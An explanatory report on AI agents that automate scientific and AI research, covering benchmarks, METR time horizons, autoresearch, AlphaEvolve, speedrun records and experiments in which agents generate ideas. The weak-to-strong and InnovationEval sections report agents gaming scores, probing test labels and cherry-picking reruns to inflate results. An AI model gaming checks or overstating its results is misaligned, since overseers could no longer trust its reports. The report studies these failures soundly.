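# AI agents in scientific research and in the development of AI

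## What does it mean for AI agents to speed up research, and for AI to help build AI?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps. It uses tools, for instance to run a program or search files, and chooses its next step based on the results. Scientists now use agents to write code, run experiments, look for proofs and analyse data. The companies that make the leading models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also use agents to develop their next models. Handing over AI research and engineering tasks to AI systems, in part or in full, is usually called the automation of AI research.

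Using AI agents to speed up AI research has attracted far more speculation than using them to speed up chemistry, because it may lead to better agents. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of people from AI companies, government and universities. According to the report, some observers see the beginnings of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, while others see something closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets. The two views rest on different assumptions about how AI research works, and on terms that are easy to confuse.

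### Agents and scaffolds

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces more text. A chatbot presents this as a conversation. If a user asks why a program crashes, the model suggests a reason, but the user has to edit the file, run it again and return with the new error message. An agent does those steps too. It may reproduce the crash, change the code, rerun the tests and return a working version.

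An AI agent is a model combined with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and sometimes other agents to work with. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on time or text.

The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so testers have to choose the scaffold carefully. A published result for "a model" is nearly always a result for that model in a particular scaffold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, first tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff then run the full test, with six independent runs on every task and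 about a thousand runs in all. Reviewers afterwards look for reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

### How a frontier model is made

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. At this point, the model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A computer feeds it text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right continuation more likely. *Understanding AI* describes the result as large chunks of the internet compressed into knobs that the model can tune. Poor text leads to poor predictions, so developers put a lot of work into collecting and cleaning the data.

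A pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a score determines how its parameters change. Reinforcement learning suits coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that it works less well when nobody can define success clearly or when confirming it takes a long time, as with the choice of a new research direction. This difference probably explains much of why agents do better at some tasks than others.

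Developers also evaluate the model for skills and dangers during training and before release, and they use the results in the next round of changes. In practice, the process is less orderly than this sequence. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI considered sorting research work by training stage but decided against it, partly because a task such as writing code for experiments is part of several stages.

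AI has been helping to build AI in modest ways for some time. Toner and colleagues describe language models that filter training data and grade answers, work that once needed human judgement. One company employee at the workshop had used internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have built himself.

### The six phases of AI research

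Epoch AI, a research institute, instead divides the work of an AI company into six phases, which Envisioning lists as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Suppose a team suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at coding. Deciding means choosing this idea over others and giving it computing power. Designing means settling which mixes to compare, on what size of model, and what result would count as success. The team then builds the datasets and code and runs the experiment, which includes watching for faults and restoring a training run that goes wrong. Next, it analyses the results to establish whether the difference is real or comes from chance or a bug. Finally, someone communicates the result to the people who will act on it.

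The phases take different amounts of time and require different skills. Researchers told Epoch AI in interviews that hypotheses are quick to produce and implementation is slow, but that both are crucial. An agent that writes all the code can therefore save a researcher many hours while leaving the direction of the project entirely to people. Deciding and analysing depend heavily on research taste, which is the ability to choose worthwhile problems and experiments and to tell which results to trust.

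### From help with a task to self-improvement

Epoch AI splits the six phases into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. A rating of 2 means AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews all of it. A rating of 5 means AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Because each task is rated separately, a company could reach 5 on monitoring its training runs while staying at 1 on choosing what to train.

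To say that AI could do *all* AI research is a much larger claim. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) describes a system that could plausibly build its own successor without people. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of this by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that no single recognisable event will mark this change, and says that in an important sense the automation of AI research is already happening.

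Recursive self-improvement is a different and older idea. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

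The definition implies that the machine could design a better one, but it does not imply an intelligence explosion. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and may require more than clever design. Experiments take time and compute, the computing power used to train models, run them and test ideas.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later gave the process its name. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he meant self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance at some task. Getting better at finding training methods might therefore qualify, while getting better at translation would not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for a loop that runs through agents, people, automated tests and hardware, not just one program that rewrites its own code, provided that each cycle's gains add to the capacity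 for the next. More AI participation does not by itself show that such a loop exists.

Full automation can therefore exist without recursive self-improvement, and vice versa. A laboratory with no human researchers would be fully automated, but it would hardly be improving itself recursively if its discoveries gradually dwindled. The loop might also work in a laboratory full of people. Companies often reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for the case without human help, which causes a fair amount of confusion. Salvaggio, a sceptic, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to.

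In September 2026, thirty-five Chinese researchers, some from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, proposed five levels of AI self-improvement in a paper called "The Last AI Built by Humans". According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), AI at Level 1 carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it finds its own weaknesses and chooses the remedies. At Levels 3 and 4, it also decides what to learn next and how to adapt once it is in use. At Level 5, it can rework the process by which it improves.

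The researchers sorted 491 existing papers on this ladder and placed 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% at Level 5. The 5.9% reflects only how much the methods leave to AI, and sustained gains from one generation of models to the next remain an open problem. The ladder measures control, not speed, and even at Level 5 people may set the objectives and veto a release. OpenAI's danger threshold, by contrast, includes whether progress now takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

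### Time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what agents can do alone. It is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An ordinary benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty and soon saturates, meaning it becomes too easy to show further improvement. Human working time puts very different tasks on a single scale.

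In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP), Rein, a METR researcher, gives examples of how long tasks take people. A person needs a few seconds to say which of several files is likely to contain a password, a task that GPT-2, a model from 2019, could do. An experienced data scientist needs a few minutes to write a short script that processes a small table of data. At the upper end, machine-learning engineers need roughly eight hours to do decently at repairing a neural network in which someone has scrambled the internal representation of words.

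To place a model on the scale, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon. When t equals H, p is one half. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter than H and would be a quarter of H if b were 1.

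The horizon of the leading models was about four minutes in March 2024. GPT-5, from August 2025, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months later. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above that length. This is because only 31 of the 228 tasks in its collection took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026).

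METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. In September 2025, Rein had given a doubling time of seven months. The horizon would grow a little over threefold a year at that rate and about tenfold at the newer one.

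The trend in time horizons is better established than the horizon of any single model. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the human times for the newest tasks are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so a model's horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

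The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. The people whose times METR uses are unfamiliar with the task, like a new employee, so an expert who knows the project would often need less time.

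The larger omission is in the kind of work, since the original tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Epoch AI objects that adjusting a small model is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. Of the six phases, the tasks cover building and running much better than deciding. When METR asked models to design evaluations that its own staff could use, the staff judged none of the results useful.

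Performance on everyday work seems to be lower as well. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the two companies with extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's, which was about nine minutes. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the comparison sets an extrapolation against a measurement and some requests at work may be too vague for anyone to fulfil. But these problems probably don't account for a gap this large, and a week-long time horizon does not justify handing an agent a week of somebody's job.

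### Uplift and acceleration

Knowing exactly what agents can do would not be enough to work out how much faster research goes. Uplift is how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster a field advances, or a company's models improve, than in an earlier period.

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and an agent makes it ten times faster. The other half still takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 55% as long, an uplift of about 1.8. The field may speed up by less than that if the extra experiments have to wait for compute, or if most of the extra ideas are poor. It may also speed up without any uplift because companies have hired more people or bought more chips. Uplift therefore cannot be used as a measure of acceleration, and acceleration alone does not show that AI caused it.

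METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities have been advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). This faster progress does not mean that each researcher at Anthropic gets twice as much done. Outsiders can check the reasoning only in part, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

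## What can research agents do when people set the goal and the score?

The easiest research job to give an agent is one where people have already chosen the goal and written a program that scores each attempt, such as making some code run faster or making a small model predict text better. In terms of Epoch AI's six phases, people have already done most of the deciding and some of the designing, and the agent does the building, running and analysing.

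### The loop

Most systems for this kind of work repeat the same few steps. The agent reads the current version of the code and its notes on earlier attempts, and proposes a change. It edits the code and runs it, and a separate program scores the result. If the score beats the best so far, the new version replaces the old one. If not, the agent goes back to the old version and tries something else. With x for the current version, x′ for the changed one and s for the score, one round is

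x becomes x′ if s(x′) > s(x), and otherwise stays as it is

The rule ensures that the recorded score never gets worse. Whether the code otherwise improves depends entirely on s. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* finds this loop in about ten systems that are described in very different terms. The systems differ in what changes (a model's parameters, code, or text such as instructions), what does the scoring, and whether the goal stays fixed.

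### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published *autoresearch*, a very small version of the loop. Only three files matter (Karpathy, 2026). The first prepares the data and contains the scoring code, and nobody changes it. The second contains a small language model and its training procedure, and the agent edits only this file. The third is a page of instructions in ordinary English, which the human edits.

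Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU, the type of chip used to train most AI models. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen before, so a lower score means better predictions. The agent may change the model's size, structure or training method, and the scores remain comparable. It can run about twelve experiments in an hour and about a hundred overnight.

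According to Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, an agent that Karpathy left running for two days carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster. The speedup on the larger model is the more important result, because a change can easily help a tiny model in a five-minute run and do nothing elsewhere.

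When Red Hat (2026), a software company, ran autoresearch for 198 experiments, the agent found that processing less text before each adjustment of the parameters allowed more adjustments in five minutes, and that this consistently beat using a larger model. This is useful for five-minute training runs but may be poor advice for runs that last weeks. The chip also matters, because an H100 GPU completed 943 training steps in the five minutes and the older A100 only 384.

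Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, methods companies have used for years to tune models automatically. AutoML also runs experiments in a loop, but it usually picks the next change by random variation or a fixed search rule. Karpathy answered that a language model can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet, and that the older methods were useless by comparison. He is probably right that the agent can try a much wider range of changes. But an 11% gain on a small model does not show how much that wider range helps. Measuring that would require running both methods on the same code with the same compute.

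The agent in autoresearch was a large commercial model tuning a different, far smaller one whose training code was 630 lines long, so this was also not a case of an AI improving itself. Kahn reports that Karpathy expects every leading company to do the same at scale, with many agents tuning small models and then applying the best ideas to larger ones.

A loop that follows a single line of attempts can miss good combinations of changes. Suppose two changes each make the model slightly worse alone but much better together. The loop tests the first and discards it because the score gets worse, then does the same with the second, so it never tests them together.

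### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, reduces this problem by keeping a population of programs. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user provides a description of the problem and a simple program that solves it, even if badly. The user normally also provides the evaluator, the code that scores each candidate.

AlphaEvolve then picks some of the better programs from its database and puts them into a prompt. A language model writes altered versions, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to mutations in natural selection. The evaluator runs and scores them, and the good ones are added to the database, which is used to build the next prompt. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system uses two models to write programs, a fast one that produces many ideas and a stronger one that produces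 fewer but better ones.

A database that kept only the highest-scoring programs would soon fill up with near copies of one program. *Record-Remix-Replay* (2026) explains the usual remedy, an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into a grid by their features and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) notes that the features can be as simple as length and complexity. A long program then competes only with other long programs, and an unusual approach can survive while its score is still mediocre. The system can also run several populations, called islands, and periodically move a few programs between them.

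Google has used AlphaEvolve to speed up its own model training. The system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made one kernel (a small program that does a single heavily used calculation) 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures are consistent with the kernel taking up about a twentieth of the training time, since a 23% speedup saves about 19% of the kernel's running time. A large speedup in one component often produces a much smaller one in the whole training run.

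Even a 1% saving is worth a lot of money on a training run of that size. Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, another widely used kernel, by up to 32.5%, and found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. The Gemini models inside AlphaEvolve helped to speed up the training of Gemini, which makes this a loop in which AI helps to build AI, although the gain from one round was only 1%.

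A year later, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool in the design of Google's AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a small store of frequently used data, where earlier work had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its models. Klarna's gain was much larger than Gemini's, perhaps because fewer specialists had already worked on the code. Any Google cloud customer has been able to buy the system since July 2026, according to an updated post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Google and its customers chose which results to publish, and they did not say how many problems AlphaEvolve failed to make progress on. The system has also improved on known results in mathematics, which a later section covers.

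### The NanoGPT speedrun

Company results rarely show what people would have achieved on the same problem, but a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun does. Under the rules in Jordan's *modded-nanogpt*, contestants train a language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs until its validation loss, a measure of its error on unseen text, falls to 3.28. Anyone can submit a faster version, and each record's code is public, so the next contestant starts from it.

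METR analysed the contest's history in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of about 31. The average record took about 4% off the time.

METR's analyst, with the help of Claude Code, sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Imported ideas, which contestants took directly from a paper or software library, made training 6.7 times faster. Adapted ideas, which needed significant changes, contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun a factor of 1.6. The factors multiply, because each record speeds up whatever the earlier records left:

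6.7 × 3.0 × 1.6 ≈ 32

The small difference from 31 comes from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, imported ideas account for about 55% of the progress and invented ones for about 14%. Most of the speed came from people who found existing ideas and got them to work, a job that suits agents.

Invention still mattered, especially in later records. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invented idea, compared with a third of the rest. That idea was Muon, a new optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters based on its errors. Developers later used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

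Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a human. Specialist teams built the four agents, Hiverge, Locus, Aster and Station, for this kind of research. The agents improved things such as memory access and the training schedule, and Station discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep.

This is weak evidence that agents lack deep ideas, because there are only four records and METR points out that they look much like a random sample of recent human ones. It is also weak evidence of what agents can do alone, because nobody has disclosed how much the human partners steered the agents, how much compute the agents used or how many attempts failed.

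### Later records by agents

In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* described how the company let two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, work for two weeks on one track of the contest. Participants in this track may change only the optimizer and related settings, and they try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude Code took the record with 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry.

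The agents were good at searching through settings and combining known methods, and they relied heavily on new ideas that people were publishing at the same time. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and the agents could not improve on the starting point. Staff intervened about a hundred times, mostly just to check on progress, but they also had to restart Claude Code when it stopped and waited for instructions, once for two and a half hours.

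People were still setting records on the main track. In May, three students at Yale cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds, after dozens of failed experiments that one of them describes in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026). In June, an automated system from the start-up Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to Wang (2026). Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes, implements and tests an idea, uses the result to choose the next experiment, and runs many lines of research at once.

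In Amazon's press release *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*, the companies say that Recursive's system "beat a two-year human leaderboard record". The wording makes the result sound larger than it was. Contestants had been lowering the record for two years, and the system lowered it by another 3%. That is slightly less than the average improvement per record but about four times the students' gain, and it came when improvements had become hard to find.

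The most informative test so far removed the help from other people's new ideas. For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, the company ran 18 models on the optimizer track without internet access, 153 times in all. Each agent started from a version that needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry had by then reached 2,600, well below the agents' record from May. Claude Fable 5 got to 2,726 steps in just under nine days, and so closed 82% of the gap:

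(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) ≈ 0.82

Claude Opus 5 came second, closing 54%, and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%. The exact ranking is uncertain because two runs of the same model typically ended up about 54 steps apart after a day, and the company continued only the most promising run of each model. Fable 5's lead of almost 200 steps is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning ingredients all resembled published methods, and the models had probably read about many of them in training. The stronger models differed from the weaker ones in how they experimented. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run, or took a crash caused by their own bug as proof that the idea was wrong. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments, retried failed ideas after the rest of the code had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped.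 Late in its run, Fable 5 began to test pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but useful together, which a simple loop that kept or discarded each change on its own would have missed.

Agents did much worse on a similar test that Prime Intellect cites, NanoGPT-Bench from the company Intology. They had about 2.7 days and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. The two tests differ in their rules, models and time limits, so the gap between this result and the 82% does not show a trend. Even so, it seems that the best agents of mid-2026 could redo most of a community's work on a narrow problem in about a week, and that people were still better at finding new methods.

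### Anthropic's code-speed test

Anthropic gives each new model a similar task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed the code up as much as it can, and the faster version still has to pass the original tests for correctness. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

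Anthropic warns that these figures don't mean it now trains its models 52 times faster, because the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. Slow code can contain dozens of inefficiencies that a good programmer would never allow into a real training run. Engineers have already removed most of these from the code for a frontier model, so even a 1% gain on Gemini was worth announcing. Prime Intellect says that Anthropic's internal evaluation of AI research skills runs on a CPU, an ordinary processor, so this test seems to run on one too. Real training uses thousands of specialised chips, and moving data between them is a large part of the difficulty.

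The human figure of 4 times is for a single working day at most, so Mythos Preview's 52 times does not mean it is 13 times as good as a person. Speedrun contestants made their code 31 times faster over almost two years, and a researcher with several weeks would presumably get well beyond 4 times. Comparing the models with each other is more informative because the task stayed the same. In eleven months, Claude went from slightly below what a person does in a day to far above it.

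### Weak-to-strong supervision

Making code faster is closer to engineering than to science. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with a more open question, in which agents had to come up with research ideas. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether agents could find better ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This stands in for the future problem of people having to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

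The weak teacher was a model with half a billion parameters and the strong student one with four billion. In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The score was the performance gap recovered, or

PGR = (a − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, a is the student's accuracy after the teacher has trained it, and c is the student's accuracy when it trains on the correct answers. If w were 60% and c were 80%, a student that reached 75% would have a PGR of 0.75.

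Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours. They proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. But 800 hours of a researcher's time would usually cost more than $18,000, and few laboratories could quickly assign nine more researchers to a problem.

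A more serious problem is that the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents tune their methods to the test data, so 0.97 probably overstates how good the methods are. Results on data the agents had never worked on are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on code.

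The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues' description, it had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested at full scale. No evidence yet shows that such ideas transfer, though this failure does not prove that they cannot. The researchers suspect that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

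How the researchers organised the agents made a large difference. When all nine started with the same instructions, they soon converged on similar ideas and did much worse, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Giving each agent a vague but different starting direction solved most of the problem. Requiring a fixed sequence of steps, from idea to plan to code, worsened the results because the agents had to run full experiments before checking with a small test whether the idea made sense.

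Early trials also led Wen and colleagues to prefer free agents to evolutionary search of the kind AlphaEvolve uses. Evolutionary search uses only each attempt's score, while an agent can read the logs, see that a setting was wrong and try the same idea again. They did not test this preference at full scale, and it may depend on the problem. Diagnosing a failure matters most when each attempt takes a lot of time or compute, and a large population is more attractive when attempts take very little.

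### Why a cheap and reliable score matters

Karpathy claims that the method lets agents work on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". The requirement that evaluation be reasonably efficient excludes a large part of research.

The simplest reason is the time and computing power that experiments take. Most attempts fail, so the method needs a lot of them. Seven hundred experiments of five minutes each fit into a few days, but if each took a week, running them one after another would take more than thirteen years. Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs used an average of 1.4 GPU-hours each. Nobody can train a frontier model 10,000 times to see which version is best, so companies use small models instead, and some of the improvements disappear at full size.

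A score also has to be accurate, because an agent that makes many attempts will get some good results by luck. Training the same model twice from different random starting numbers gives slightly different results. If a useless change has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, a researcher who tries ten will probably not be fooled, but an agent that tries 700 will find about 35 that look like improvements. In its August test, Prime Intellect therefore accepted a record only after eight training runs from starting numbers that the agent could not choose. The average result had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries.

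Finally, the score has to measure what people want, since agents will exploit any difference between the two. The weak-to-strong agents found several. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, which made the teacher unnecessary. On the coding task, agents simply ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Other agents worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but they had predicted none of the tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found another. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

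Developers can also use a good score to train the agent. In the talk *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) pointed out that a speedrun works both as a test and as a source of reward for reinforcement learning, since beating the record is a clear success. Such training may partly explain why results such as Anthropic's improved so fast.

Choosing the score is still difficult work for people. The specialists in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, often because they saw what they had left unspecified only after the first results. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in their field to also move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without cheating. They chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it has a single objective measure of success,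 and Anthropic notes that most AI alignment problems are much less tidy.

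## Can agents carry out an open-ended research project on their own?

In an open-ended project, the researcher has no program that measures whether each attempt is better than the last. If the question is whether a language model's personality consists of traits that can be adjusted separately, for example, the researcher has to work out what would count as an answer, which experiments could provide it, and when the results are good enough to share. An agent running such a project has to do the deciding and designing that people do in advance for a speedrun.

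### The AI Scientist

The best-known attempt to automate a whole project is The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI and several university researchers released in August 2024. The first version needed a template for each topic, a small working program written by people. A language model proposed changes to the program, searched the literature for earlier work on the same idea, edited and ran the code, and wrote a paper about the results. In a separate call, a language model reviewed the paper using a conference review form. Because every project started from a template, the system rarely went far beyond what its developers had set up.

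*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a later version that writes its experiment code from scratch and explores many variants as a tree. Each node is one version of the code and its results. The system builds on the promising versions, tries to repair those that crash, and drops the rest. It works through four stages: getting a basic experiment to run, tuning it, running the main experiments, and removing one component at a time to see which ones matter. Then it writes the paper.

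The developers submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, which accepted one. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), the reviewers gave it scores of 6 (weak accept), 7 (accept) and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The system wrote the whole paper, including the supplementary information, making it the first paper written entirely by AI to pass peer review at a workshop of this standing.

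This shows that a system could already produce a coherent short paper in early 2025. It says much less about how good such papers usually are, because the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with roughly a third at the main conference. Three attempts also make one success fairly likely. If each paper had only a 30% chance, the chance that at least one got in would be

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

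The system generated about forty ideas in two batches, and the developers picked the three that seemed most interesting and best suited to the workshop. They compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They wanted to find out whether at least one paper could pass, so they did not measure how often the system succeeds.

Peer review is a noisy test even at the best conferences. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, another leading conference, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees and found that about half of the accepted papers would change if they ran the review again. In the same year as the ICLR result, Intology announced that a paper by its system Zochi had got into the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language research, which is harder than getting into a workshop. But reviewers at any venue see only the finished paper and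 spend a few hours on it, so they cannot easily tell whether an agent has added anything that an expert on the question would want to know.

### Rediscovering a published method

A more demanding test is to compare an agent's work with a real discovery that it has never seen. Epoch AI did this with InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarised the first results in October. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method for training models after pretraining. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that fails a coding task gets little information beyond its low score. SDPO also gives the model feedback, such as an error message, and uses the answers it would give with that feedback as the target for further training.

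Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. The agents had to develop a new training method that beat a strong existing one, which meant finding an idea, implementing it, analysing the results and trying again. They had a score to improve, as in a speedrun, but each experiment took far more compute, and the instructions required more than a recombination of familiar tricks. Each agent's result is its method's gain over the existing method as a share of SDPO's gain, calculated in the same way as the performance gap recovered in the weak-to-strong experiment.

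GPT-5.6 Sol got 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training considerably slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part that the task allowed, the share fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from earlier methods that the agent copied. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

These are poor results for thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but SDPO is a demanding standard. It was published because it worked, and most human ideas for new training methods don't. A good researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet might well have found nothing. InnovationEval has covered only one discovery so far, so it cannot show how often agents would match a more modest paper. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

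### How rerunning inflates a result

The agents also overstated their results. When they could not make progress, both repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best one. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training).

To see how much this can inflate a result, suppose that a method's scores vary from run to run around an average μ with a standard deviation σ, and that they follow a normal distribution. The best of n runs will then on average score

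μ + cₙσ

where cₙ depends only on the number of runs. It is about 1.2 for 5 runs, 1.5 for 10, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100.

If an existing method scores 60% on average with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 20 runs of an equally good new method will score about 61.9%. Only about 3% of single runs would do that well, so a reader who doesn't know about the other 19 would probably believe the new method is better. Going from 1 run to 20 raises the best score by 1.9 standard deviations, and going from 20 to 100 raises it by only about 0.6 more.

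One remedy is to run the winning version again from new random starting numbers, as Prime Intellect did before accepting a speedrun record. Its expected score then falls back to 60%. Another is to make the comparison fair by giving the old method 20 attempts too.

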